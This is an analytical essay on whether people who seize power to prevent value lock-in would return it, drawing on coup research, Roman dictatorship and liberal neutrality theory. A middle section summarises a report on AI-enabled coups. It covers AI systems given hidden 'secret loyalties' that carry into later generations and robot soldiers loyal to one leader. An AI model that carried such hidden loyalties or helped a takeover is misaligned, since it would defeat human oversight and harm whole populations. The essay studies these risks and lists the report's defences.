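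In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Nancy Bermeo (2016) calls a coup *promissory* if its leaders present the removal of an elected government as a defence of democracy and publicly promise to hold elections as soon as possible. She classified coups by the formal statements their leaders issued after taking power. Only about a third of successful coups against democracies before 1990 were promissory, compared with 85% since then.

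Bermeo studied what happened after the twelve successful promissory coups of 1990 to 2012. In Haiti, the coup leaders never held an election, and a foreign intervention brought back the elected president three years later. The other eleven coups led to elections, after five months in Honduras but more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. Coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Political and civil rights later improved substantially only in Lesotho.

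The estimate of h from these cases depends on what counts as giving power back. Opponents of the coup eventually won an election in five of the twelve cases, or 42%, a little below the 46% that the directors needed in the worked example. But in Niger the opponents won only after the leader of the first coup had been killed in a second, and in Thailand the army took power again in 2014. If the directors have to deliver the better democracy they promised, the figure is one in twelve. After Bermeo wrote, Gambia's coup leader lost an election in 2016 and left once neighbouring states had sent in troops, and Fiji's lost one in 2022, 16 years after his coup.

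Surveys of coups in general are more hopeful. According to Inclusive Peace (2025), a research organisation, most juntas give up executive power, after four years on average, though the army often keeps a large role in politics and business. But the recent wave of coups in Africa looks worse than that average. Inclusive Peace (2026) saw no sign that the military rulers of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso planned to hand over power soon. Mali's ruler has broken several promises to hold elections, according to *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa*. Gabon held an election in 2025, but CSIS's *Africa’s Complicated Democratic Landscape* concludes that the vote consolidated military power while appearing democratic.

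In Guinea-Bissau, officers seized power on 26 November 2025 and promised a one-year transition. On the first anniversary they postponed the elections to November 2028, as Sambu (2026) reports in *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*. They said the technical, material and financial conditions were not in place, although they had organised a referendum in August that expanded the president's powers. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, had warned in allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Coup* that timetables like this one were increasingly symbolic.

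Coup leaders have a good reason to promise temporary rule even if they don't mean it. Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023), in *Our rule is only temporary*, found that since the Cold War such promises have reduced protests at home and hostile reactions abroad. Outsiders therefore learn little from the promise about whether the leaders will step down, just as the founder would learn little from the directors' promise.

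### Coups against dictators

Bermeo's twelve coups all removed elected governments. Coups against dictators might have better results, because there is less freedom to lose. In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell studied authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2008. They defined a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the country's leader. They found that a coup in the previous three years roughly doubled a country's chance of becoming democratic, defined as reaching 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10.

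Their explanation is that new rulers need legitimacy and economic growth, which elections help provide, while a dictator who survives a failed coup takes it as a warning to reform. They did not think coups usually end well. Democratisation is rare, so doubling its chance still leaves other outcomes far more likely.

Other political scientists studied 285 dictatorships up to 2015 and reached a gloomier conclusion. Since 1990, 40% of successful coups against dictators have led to democracy within two years, up from 14% during the Cold War, but half have installed a new dictatorship. In the main statistical tests, coups strongly raised the chance of a new dictatorship and had no reliable effect on the chance of democracy.

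The two sides disagree partly because they compared the years after a coup with different sets of other years. The sceptics compared years within each regime, because differences between regimes can mislead. Military governments, for example, suffer more coups and are also more likely to democratise, with or without one. But some regimes are so short-lived that they exist only in the aftermath of a coup. They have no ordinary years to compare, so they drop out of the calculation. This happened to 16 regimes after 1990, half of which became democracies. When researchers compare years within each country instead, the positive effect reappears.

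That doesn't prove the case for coups, because many of the 16 regimes began when soldiers overthrew a democracy. Counting the end of those regimes as a success would credit coups with restoring democracies that earlier coups had destroyed. Only four of the missing cases clearly support the optimists' view: Haiti after 1988, Guinea-Bissau after 2003, Niger after 2010 and Egypt after 2011. Soldiers have since overthrown an elected government in all four countries.

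Powell later doubted the part of the finding about failed coups. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, re-examined the 13 countries that had become democratic after a failed coup. In 11 of them, a ruler had also fallen around the same time, through a successful coup or otherwise, which is a more obvious cause of democratization.

Newer studies examine which coups lead to democracy. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, sorted 477 coups and coup attempts by who led them. Coups by officers outside the political elite about doubled the chance of a democratic transition, while coups by generals and others already close to power had no clear effect. The estimate for insiders was also positive, but smaller and less certain, so the two groups may differ less than these results suggest. Insiders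 succeeded 76% of the time, however, and outsiders 29%. If this pattern holds in other cases, the people most likely to succeed in seizing power are not the most likely to open it up to others.

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, looked instead at whether a large nonviolent protest movement was already under way. In non-democracies, a successful coup without such a movement lowered a country's Polity score by about one point in the first year. With one, the score rose by about 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for a protest movement without a coup. But Albrecht and Koehler have reported that coups set off by popular uprisings are *less* likely to lead to democracy, so the question is still open. In any case, a company that seized power in secret would have no protest movement supporting it.

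### Four countries

Portugal is the most successful case. On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement, mostly junior officers tired of fighting colonial wars, overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years. Their programme promised an elected constituent assembly within a year, and the Portuguese voted for one on the first anniversary of the coup. Radical officers still hoped to continue the revolution whatever the voters wanted. Dahl and Gleditsch describe how anti-communist rallies in 1975 strengthened the moderates in the army, who put down a revolt by radical troops that November. A democratic constitution followed in April 1976, but a council of officers could still strike down laws until 1982.

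Turkey's army has returned power to elected governments several times but kept enough influence to force out later ones. In 1960 officers overthrew the elected but increasingly repressive government of Adnan Menderes, hanged him and two of his ministers, and held elections after 17 months. The constitution of 1961 gave commanders a formal voice in government. In 1971 the generals brought down another government by sending it a memorandum. In 1980 they dissolved parliament, banned the parties and detained hundreds of thousands of people. They allowed an election in 1983, and the party they favoured lost, but a new constitution in 1982 had strengthened the commanders' voice in government and made the junta's leader president for seven years. In 1997 the generals forced out an Islamist prime minister without taking power themselves.

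Of the four cases, Algeria in 1992 comes closest to protective preemption. In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front won 188 of the 231 seats decided in the first round of a parliamentary election and was almost certain to win a majority in the second. Some of its leaders had openly rejected democracy, so the fear that this free election would be Algeria's last had some basis. In January the generals pushed out the president and cancelled the second round. A council took over for the rest of his term, and the army then passed the presidency to the defence minister, a retired general. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people.

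The generals' seizure of power succeeded and the feared lock-in did not happen, but Algerians got neither an open system nor peace. That outcome was worse than the "closed but benign" order described in the test. A defender of the generals can say that they did prevent an Islamist state, and nobody knows how an Islamist government would have behaved.

In Egypt, the army removed the dictator Hosni Mubarak during the mass protests of 2011 and handed the presidency to an elected Islamist, Mohamed Morsi, in 2012. Morsi soon issued a decree that barred courts from overturning his decisions. In July 2013, after enormous protests against him, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi deposed him, installed a senior judge as interim president and promised early elections. Security forces killed more than 800 protesters in one day that August. Sisi won the presidency in 2014 with about 97% of the vote, and constitutional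 changes in 2019 allowed him to stay until 2030.

Foreign governments did little to hold him to his promise. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states immediately offered $12 billion in aid, according to Oxford University Press (2016). The American government avoided the word "coup" and continued its own aid, as *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* recounts.

The law professor Ozan Varol gave the best-known defence of such interventions in a 2012 article, "The Democratic Coup d'État", written before Morsi's fall. Varol thought most coups were bad for democracy but that a few were not, such as those in Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Egypt in 2011. In a democratic coup, a widely respected army, usually a conscript one, removes an authoritarian ruler who has refused to leave despite persistent popular opposition. It soon holds free elections and transfers power to the winners. Varol predicted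 that the soldiers would write protections for themselves into the new constitution.

The article shows that a coup can be followed by a return to elected government. But the last two conditions are what a cautious actor needs to predict, so nobody can recognise a democratic coup until it is over. The directors would not meet most of the other conditions, because the founder is not yet a dictator, no population has risen against him, and they would be overriding many elected governments to stop him.

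### Dictators with a time limit

Some constitutions have tried to ensure that emergency power is given back by setting its limits in advance. In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a *dictator* to deal with a particular crisis, normally at the Senate's request. The dictator had to give up the office when the job was done or after six months, whichever came first. In the most famous story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and was home again in about two weeks. Much of that is probably legend, but for about three centuries Roman dictators did step down.

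The written limit was only part of the reason. A dictator commanded citizens who expected to go back to their farms, while the consuls and the Senate stayed in place around him. He would also spend the rest of his life among the rivals he had briefly outranked. By the first century BC, soldiers served for years at a time and relied on their general for land and plunder. Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched such an army on Rome and became dictator in 82 BC, with no time limit, to restore the republic. Julius Caesar held the office for longer and longer terms and took it for life in 44 BC, weeks before a group of senators murdered him.

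Sulla shows that an unchecked ruler can give up power voluntarily. He had his enemies hunted down and killed, rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, and then resigned, although nobody could have forced him to. But Romans began to undo his settlement within a decade, and other generals had learned from him that an army could take Rome. The directors might therefore keep their word and still fail to keep the future open, if others learned from them how to seize power.

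The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied emergency government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States for *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He believed that democracies sometimes need emergency government to survive, and he set out eleven conditions for using it safely. The most important ones for a would-be protector are that the people who will hold the emergency powers must not be the ones who declare the emergency or declare it over. Rossiter also wanted every measure to have a legal basis, the ending to be arranged at the start, no change to be permanent, and the old arrangements to be restored as fully as possible. He thought those in charge should represent everyone who wants to defend the existing order, and should answer for what they did.

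Germany's Weimar constitution shows how easily a parliament's check on emergency powers can fail. It let the president rule by decree and let parliament revoke the decrees, but the president could also dissolve parliament. When parliament revoked a set of decrees in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them.

A coalition could meet most of Rossiter's conditions if its members kept enough strength to stop whoever acted for them. A company that seized power alone would immediately break the two conditions about who decides, even if it sincerely accepted the other nine.

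### Who made them leave

Rulers who gave up power usually faced people who could make it difficult to stay. In The Conversation, a political scientist who studies African coups reported that juntas withdrew in half of 32 post-coup situations around the world since 1989. Juntas tended to hold on if the coup had served the interests of the army as a whole, and to leave if other soldiers opposed them or civil society groups could rally the population. Dependence on foreign aid made no visible difference. Economic ties may matter more, since *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization* (Powell and Chacha, 2017) linked them to a return to democracy. Coup leaders are rarely secure. Fewer than half last two years, according to Dahl and Gleditsch.

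A cautious director could fairly object that she is not much like a general in a poor country. The sample is also skewed, because it includes only people who seized power and leaves out officers who doubted themselves and stayed in their barracks. A director who had agonised over the decision might well be more trustworthy than the average coup leader. But people who doubt themselves that much may be the least likely to act, and Algeria's generals could have claimed to be reluctant too.

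The biggest gap in the evidence is that no ruler has ever had decisive power over the whole world. The optimist in the LessWrong debate thought such security would improve a ruler's behaviour, and past rulers had reason to fear leaving office. Dahl and Gleditsch cite research showing that 2% of leaders who leave office in the regular way are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 37% of those who lose power irregularly. The directors could protect themselves from everyone while in charge, but they would have to give up that protection to leave.

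On the other hand, the directors would escape the pressures that pushed most past rulers out. Whatever power did to their characters, no rival regiment, foreign army or general strike could hurt them. The record comes almost entirely from rulers who did face such threats, so an estimate of h based on it is probably too high for the directors.

### When nobody is needed

Even the harshest dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can limit a dictator's power if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Amodei worried that AI could remove this limit, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the same argument in much more detail.

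The report describes three ways AI could help a small group take and keep power. Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems that obey those leaders personally. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. An AI company's chief executive could give systems a *secret loyalty*, a hidden aim that each generation of AI builds into the next, until it reaches a system the army uses. And a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or design weapons without employees who might expose them.

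After a coup of this kind, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped. Portugal's moderate officers would have had no troops to command. If the country led the world in AI, the group might go on to control the rest of the world.

All of this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. The first two routes also require institutions to have adopted it. The report doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable, since AI systems could refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Its recommendations include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, letting outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no one person controls enough of it to take over.

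A defender of seizure could add that the directors might use AI to bind themselves, by building machine soldiers that would obey an elected assembly from a fixed date and ignore any order to the contrary. This would be a better guarantee than any junta has offered. But outsiders would need to verify that the soldiers had no secret loyalties, which would be hard. The directors could also change the instructions before that date, unless they had made them impossible to change. In that case they would have locked in their own choice of who should inherit power, and under what rules.

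People who seize power to protect a free order might have less time to give it back than they expect. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), William MacAskill describes *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only ten years. They can use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty more. This can happen without anyone planning permanent rule, and the point of no return may come long before anyone has the technology to rule forever. MacAskill thinks the same process could stretch a short pause for reflection into a longer one.

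An invented example shows why he speaks of escape velocity. Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period lasts twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have about a 48% chance of lasting 1,270 years, but they will eventually lose power. If each period's security lets them halve the risk in the next, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

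A reader of MacAskill's post objected that he seems to assume the rulers' motives stay the same. Even if the directors spent their first ten years arranging their own departure, they would reach the end with some danger still unsolved and a respectable argument for a short extension. Guinea-Bissau's officers justified their two extra years by warning that a premature election could damage public confidence in the vote.

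## Can a protective order be neutral between values?

Rulers who promise to leave tend to find reasons to stay, so a cautious actor might prefer to rely on rules. The directors could help set up a protective order that has a few simple rules and otherwise lets people live as they like. They would want to tell the founder that the rules favor neither his ideal society nor anyone else's. If that were true, the rules would be far easier to justify than a way of life imposed on everybody.

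William MacAskill's lock-in paradox gives a reason to doubt that a protective order can be neutral between values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he writes that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent "a more thorough-going lock-in of values", a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his critical review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill thinks that a world without such rules would still select between values, because the ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their competitors would gradually suppress the others. The protections he has in mind include free speech and antitrust-style international limits on the population of any one country.

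The video makers at A Happier World, who adapted the book, would lock in habits such as reason, reflection and empathy, a paradox they say they are "happy to live with". Many people would object. Someone who believes that God has already settled the main moral questions, for example, may not want public life organised around reflecting on them. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people should not lock in the Western values they have, so it would be awkward for him if the protected institutions turned out to embody those values.

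### What "neutral" could mean

Suppose a town bans loud noise after ten at night so that people can sleep. Everyone needs sleep, so people can accept the reason for the ban whatever their view of the good life. This makes the ban *neutral in its justification*. But if one of the town's religions holds its main service at midnight, with drums, the ban is not *neutral in its effects*, because it makes that religion harder to practise than the others.

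John Rawls attempted a neutral justification in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Earlier liberals such as Kant and Mill had defended free institutions as part of a whole philosophy of individual independence, which many religious and traditional people reject. Rawls wanted principles that these people could accept too. Under his test of legitimacy, the use of political power is fully proper only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse (quoted in Larmore 1999, *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*). He hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist each support the same constitution for their own reasons.

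Larmore shares this aim but thinks Rawls was not clear enough about its moral basis. Reasonable people who discuss the good life in good faith tend to disagree more the longer they talk. This disagreement alone is no reason to look for common ground, since someone who noticed it could equally decide to impose the truth by force. People look for common ground because they think it wrong to coerce others on terms they have no reason to accept. Larmore calls this commitment respect for persons, and in *Respect for Persons* (2005) he again makes it the moral basis of political liberalism. The principle is modest, but it is still a moral view that some people reject.

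The founder might be one of them. He may have read his critics carefully, answered them politely and remained convinced that his society should be permanent. That would make him reasonable in Larmore's sense, which only requires someone to think and argue in good faith. Rawls calls people reasonable if they are willing to seek fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. By that standard the founder is unreasonable, and nobody has to justify the constitution to him. Rawls's neutrality therefore covers only people who have already given up on imposing their views.

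Larmore adds in a footnote that respect for persons can't explain why a particular group should see itself as one people under one set of rules. He thinks that sense of unity comes from shared history, especially the memory of conflicts in which people tried to force their faith on each other. Europeans had a century of religious wars to remember, but a worldwide order would have to rely on much less shared memory.

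### The trouble with both kinds

The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, points out that requiring only a neutral justification for laws permits too much. Legislators might establish the majority religion only to make citizens more obedient, without any view on whether it is true. That reason favours no faith, but members of the other faiths would hardly call the policy neutral. Requiring laws to have neutral effects would rule out too much, because almost every policy helps some ways of life more than others. Even basic liberties make it harder for a dull and unpopular way of life to keep its followers, because they are free to leave.

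Patten therefore proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which requires the state to help or hinder every conception of the good equally, whatever the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. It treats softball and cricket alike, even if the many softball players get their games and the few cricketers can't find enough people for a match. Equal treatment is a more realistic aim for a protective order than equal effects.

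A protective order still rests on a value, as Patten openly says. He wants people to have a fair opportunity to live by the views they hold, so he thinks the state doesn't have to be neutral toward views that would deny others that opportunity. Someone who demanded neutrality for such a view would be asking the state to respect his choices by helping him override everyone else's. This is a reply to a founder who complains of unfair treatment, but not to one who never asked for fairness and only wants to win.

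The philosopher Joseph Raz rejected the aim of neutrality between values in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought personal autonomy was valuable only if people could choose between good options, and that many good options need public support. One of his examples was monogamous marriage, which two people can't practise without a culture that recognises it. Strict neutrality, he warned, "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*). He also thought some ways of life were worthless and demeaning, and that governments could curb them. In his view, a government has no duty to give all views an equal chance of success, and it may rely on its own judgement of which are good.

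His argument works much better for a country than for the world. If a government misjudges which lives are worthless, voters can remove it, or at worst people can move abroad. A world authority that made the same mistake would create the lock-in that the order was supposed to prevent. Raz's warning about neglect still applies, since an order that only stops conquest may let small languages and old crafts disappear. But countries inside the order could pay to support them.

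### Two frameworks with very little in them

If a world authority should judge as little as possible, the obvious approach is to give it very few rules. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a single society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. He thought there was no such society, and proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked. Communities could be as strict as their members would accept, provided they could leave, and could recruit by persuasion but not by force. Nozick admitted that "imperialistic" utopians, who want everyone to live in one kind of community, would oppose the framework. This did not much trouble him, since nobody can satisfy everyone.

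Chandran Kukathas wanted even less central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictured society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, with no authority entitled to reform them. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he says our basic interest lies in not being forced into ends we find repugnant, rather than in being able to choose our ends. On this view, a sect does not wrong its members merely by never encouraging them to question anything. This makes his archipelago more welcoming to closed-minded groups than Nozick's framework or Rawls's constitution.

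But someone has to make sure that people can leave. Suppose the elders of a remote community of 5,000 people take away the phone and papers of a woman who wants to go. Somebody has to hear her complaint, enter the community against the elders' wishes, protect her on the way out and find a place that will take her in. An agency able to do this everywhere would have much of the power that worried the directors. Without such an agency, the elders decide whether she can go. Leaving can also be financially ruinous. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court held that men expelled from a Hutterite farming colony, which owned all property in common, had no claim to a share of its assets. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin pointed out that women often have the least schooling and money to help them leave, even where they have the most reason to go.

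Children are a harder case, because they can't leave by themselves and their upbringing affects whether they will ever be able to. Nozick said somebody must ensure they learn about the alternatives, though he saw that some communities would object. Kukathas was prepared to let communities raise children unschooled, because he thought a powerful central authority was more dangerous than scattered, oppressive local ones.

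In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, because more schooling threatened the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had mostly ignored what the children themselves wanted. He wrote that a child who might have become a pianist or an astronaut could lose that chance for good. A protective order would face a similar choice, since requiring schooling until 18 would side with Douglas against the Amish, and requiring none would allow thousands of small, lifelong lock-ins.

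### Does every order pick an enemy?

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought that talk of neutral rules usually disguised a struggle for power. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that politics depends on the distinction between friend and enemy. He was especially suspicious of wars fought in the name of humanity. Humanity has no enemy on this planet, he reasoned, so a state that claims to fight for it treats its opponents as less than human and may then feel free to do anything to them.

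A protective order that speaks for all future generations is open to this criticism. The founder has published a plan for a decent society, and the order's supporters could easily come to see him as the enemy of trillions of people.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe borrows from Schmitt while rejecting his politics. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus excludes somebody, and that Rawls hides this by calling the people he excludes "unreasonable", which presents a political decision as a description. She would rather admit the conflict and turn enemies into *adversaries*, who still try to defeat each other but accept each other's right to fight by democratic means. In international politics, she prefers several centres of power to a single world order.

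They are right that no order can include everyone, but orders can differ greatly in how much they exclude people. An order can forbid the founder to disable other countries' computers and still let him publish his plan, build his society with volunteers and campaign against the rule. Losing that campaign wouldn't make him an enemy of the state, just as losing an argument over a speed limit wouldn't. Mouffe's own proposal excludes people too, because her adversaries must share a basic commitment to liberty and equality. Schmitt's theory gives no reason to keep the excluded group small, and in 1934 he publicly defended Hitler's murder of political rivals.

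### A charter with four clauses

It is easier to see who loses from an actual set of rules. Suppose a coalition proposes this charter for the whole world:

1. Nobody may take over another community by force.
2. Everyone may leave the community they live in.
3. Nobody may claim resources in space permanently.
4. The members review the charter every 20 years.

A ban on conquest most obviously disadvantages people who sincerely believe they have a duty to spread the true faith, or the revolution, by force. The coalition can tell them that the ban also protects them from being conquered. That may persuade them while they are weak, but not once they expect to win. Rawls called such a truce a *modus vivendi* and thought it too fragile because each side would drop it as soon as the balance of power shifted.

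Some losers are more sympathetic. One is a neighbouring country that wants to overthrow a government that is carrying out a massacre. The coalition could write in an exception, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a massacre. Another is a people whose land an empire took 50 years before the charter. A ban on conquest makes that old conquest permanent, which is hard to defend to them unless the charter also gives them a peaceful way to press their claim.

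The clause would also be a problem for the directors. If they seized power to impose the charter, they would break its first rule.

**A right to leave.** Some traditions hold that people are born into obligations they can't resign from. Larmore describes a modern version of this view, in which certain goods, such as shared customs or faith, are available only to people who don't think of their allegiance as a choice. A right to leave makes it harder to think that way. The coalition can reply that the clause only prevents force, so members can still regard their duties as unchosen. This is a fairly good reply for adults, but it won't satisfy a community that expects to lose most of its young people once they know they can go. If the charter also obliges other countries to admit those who leave, it overrides the views of anyone who believes a nation should control its own borders.

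**No permanent claims in space.** According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill worries that the first settlers' laws could determine who gets to use other worlds far into the future. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bars states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, though a 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract there.

The clause conflicts with the view, usually traced to John Locke, that people come to own unowned land by working on it. Under this view, a family that spent a century making an asteroid habitable would have a strong claim to it, and Nozick, who defended permanent property, would probably agree. But Locke also required people to leave enough, and as good, for others. The coalition could argue that the first arrivals, with machines that copy themselves, might leave nothing, and it could offer renewable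 200-year leases instead. A Lockean could accept such a lease, but a persecuted religious group seeking refuge from the rest of humanity could not, because it would still have a landlord. Carlsmith's "locusts", which only want to consume and expand, would have no reason to accept any version of the clause.

**Review every 20 years.** This clause threatens anyone who thinks some questions should never be reopened, even though it seems to leave the most open. An abolitionist would be appalled by a scheduled vote on whether people may own each other. Suppose that after 40 years a large majority wants to repeal the right to leave. If the review allows that, the charter gives would-be rulers a regular chance to achieve lock-in legally. If it doesn't, the right to leave is permanent, and the coalition has locked in its own values.

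The coalition could compromise by allowing repeal only if two reviews in a row approve it, with a majority in every region. No single generation of leaders could then easily close the future, and nothing would be strictly permanent. The abolitionist still loses a little, since slavery would be very hard but not impossible to restore. The founder also loses, because he wants a permanent society and later reviews could undo anything he builds under the charter.

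None of the clauses requires anyone to say which life is best, so the charter can be roughly neutral in its justification. But its effects are not neutral, and some of the people who lose out under it are neither cruel nor foolish.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Germany has tried partial lock-in since 1949. Under Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, no majority may amend away human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, the social state or the division of the country into states that share in making its laws. A two-thirds vote in each house of parliament can change most of the rest. The drafters remembered that in March 1933 the Nazis had pushed a law through parliament that gave Hitler's government the power to legislate. That law passed with the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

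The clause rules out what some people sincerely want, such as a monarchy or a single central government for Germany. It also makes things harder for European federalists, because the Constitutional Court held in 2009 that Germany could not join a European federal state without a new constitution adopted by the German people.

Someone has to interpret the protected principles, and judges disagree about them. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment that let police bug private homes, but it read the amendment narrowly and struck down much of the law implementing it. Two judges thought the amendment itself violated human dignity. The court never struck down an amendment under the clause in the clause's first 75 years, so the clause's main effect may have been to discourage politicians from proposing amendments that would violate it.

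Germany could rely on the clause partly because its courts stayed independent. Honduras had a similar clause in its 1982 constitution, which limited presidents to a single term and forbade anyone to amend the limit. In 2012 Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges who heard constitutional cases. In 2015 the new judges declared the limit inapplicable, and in 2017 Hernández, by then president, won a second term. An unamendable clause is therefore secure only while the judges who interpret it remain independent.

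The usual defence of such clauses is that people sometimes become freer by binding themselves. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Elster later became much more doubtful about applying this idea to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quoted a historian's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others, which he thought was close to the truth. The directors' charter would bind the founder far more than it would bind the directors, because the directors never wanted to conquer anyone.

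The American political theorist Stephen Holmes offered a different defence in a 1988 essay on precommitment, arguing that rules can create abilities as well as restrict them. Without grammar people could hardly say anything, and without fixed rules for holding elections a majority could not make a decision. Holmes discussed Thomas Jefferson's 1789 suggestion to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because by Jefferson's calculations most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead by then. Madison answered that regular expiry would leave gaps in government, encourage factions and make property insecure. A generation that had to rebuild its institutions from nothing would have less freedom to do anything else.

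Holmes's defence best suits the charter's second and fourth clauses, because later generations need some way to leave and some way to decide. It doesn't justify every restriction the charter's drafters happen to like. Germany's federal structure, for example, is reasonable, but France is a democracy without one.

A scheduled review is milder than Jefferson's expiry date, since the old rules continue unless people vote to change them. But a right to revise the rules can exist for generations without leading to much revision. New York's constitution requires the state to ask its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise it, and they voted no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. That could mean they were content, or that people rarely vote for an upheaval whose outcome they can't foresee.

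### What more should the order do?

MacAskill has since described a more ambitious goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses *viatopia* for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to lost travellers who don't know where they should go but can still climb to higher ground. Some of its features are things nearly any society would want, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. Others would help society to steer:

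- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
- cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values
- organising collective debate so that better arguments win over time
- designing decisions so that people can realise what they value as fully as possible
- making these structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

MacAskill calls the list provisional. It requires much more than the four-clause charter, which only restrains people. The charter would leave alone a village that taught its children to revere their ancestors and never question them, whereas a viatopia would try to make the children more reflective. Larmore thinks a reflective attitude to inherited ways of life is only one value among others, and that giving it supreme authority can blind people to the rest. By his standard, the second feature favors one value over others. The last feature brings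 back the lock-in paradox, since structures that nobody can easily overturn are partly locked in.

Hanson doubts that the danger is great enough to justify so much structure. He thinks MacAskill conflates two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and enforce its values forever, or competition could gradually make the fittest values the most common. Hanson's objection to the takeover story is that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Cities, nations and firms can last a long time, and their values change a lot. Software doesn't age, but it keeps changing and tends to break. This is a fair point about past organisations, but Finnveden and colleagues described ways for an AI-run institution to store its goals exactly and check itself against them, which no city has ever done.

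His other objection is more damaging to a protective order. A central power strong enough to limit competition between countries, or to hold the world in a long period of reflection, might itself lock values in. Hanson expects competition to make values converge eventually, but guesses that a central regulator would make them converge much faster. Schliesser makes a related point about the technical case for permanent lock-in, which assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers first agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. He finds so much agreement utopian. Supporters of a worldwide charter hope for the same agreement, so if they got it, they would create the conditions for the lock-in they fear.

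MacAskill can reply that doing nothing is risky too. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects events in this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, people will settle many important questions soon, with or without a charter.

Schliesser instead argues that the absence of empire is good for a variety of values, and that anyone who wants such variety should think about the institutions that prevent empire. MacAskill admires China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for influence. Schliesser points out that historians also call this era the Warring States period. Renaissance Italy similarly combined intellectual brilliance with political division and constant war. Schliesser doesn't think such variety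 requires war, and mentions older theories that trace pluralism to the division of labour or to free speech.

The Chinese case also shows the weakness of relying on rival powers alone. In 221 BC one of the warring states, Qin, conquered the rest and suppressed the competing schools. So a balance of power can protect pluralism for centuries, yet still end with many people dead in wars and one state in control. Schliesser's advice is most useful as a guide to who should enforce a charter. Enforcement shared among many governments, as in Critch's pivotal process, is harder to turn into an empire, though it may also be slow to act against an actual empire.

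### Degrees of neutrality

No protective order treats every worldview equally well, so it makes more sense to ask how neutral one is. That depends mostly on its scope, which determines how many people lose and how much; on whether its rules can be revised, which determines whether those people can hope to change them; and on whether anyone consulted them before the rules took effect.

| Order | Scope | Revisability | Who was consulted |
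|---|---|---|---|
| Protected core of Germany's Basic Law | One country; dignity, democracy, the rule of law, federalism | No amendment; possibly a wholly new constitution | Delegates chosen by western German state parliaments, then those parliaments; no referendum |
| Four-clause charter, agreed by treaty | The whole world; force, exit, space, review | Two reviews in a row, with a majority in every region | Governments, and their voters where they have any |
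| The same charter, imposed after a seizure | The same on paper, plus whatever the enforcer adds | As long as the enforcer allows it | The directors |
| Viatopia | The whole of society, including how people reflect and debate | Deliberately hard to overturn | Not specified |

The charter has the same wording in both versions, and the reasons for it are equally neutral. The versions differ in what the wording can't control. Under the treaty, a government that hates the clause on space can bargain for longer leases before it signs, and several members can refuse to enforce a rule that one of them is abusing. After a seizure, people who object can only ask the directors for a change.

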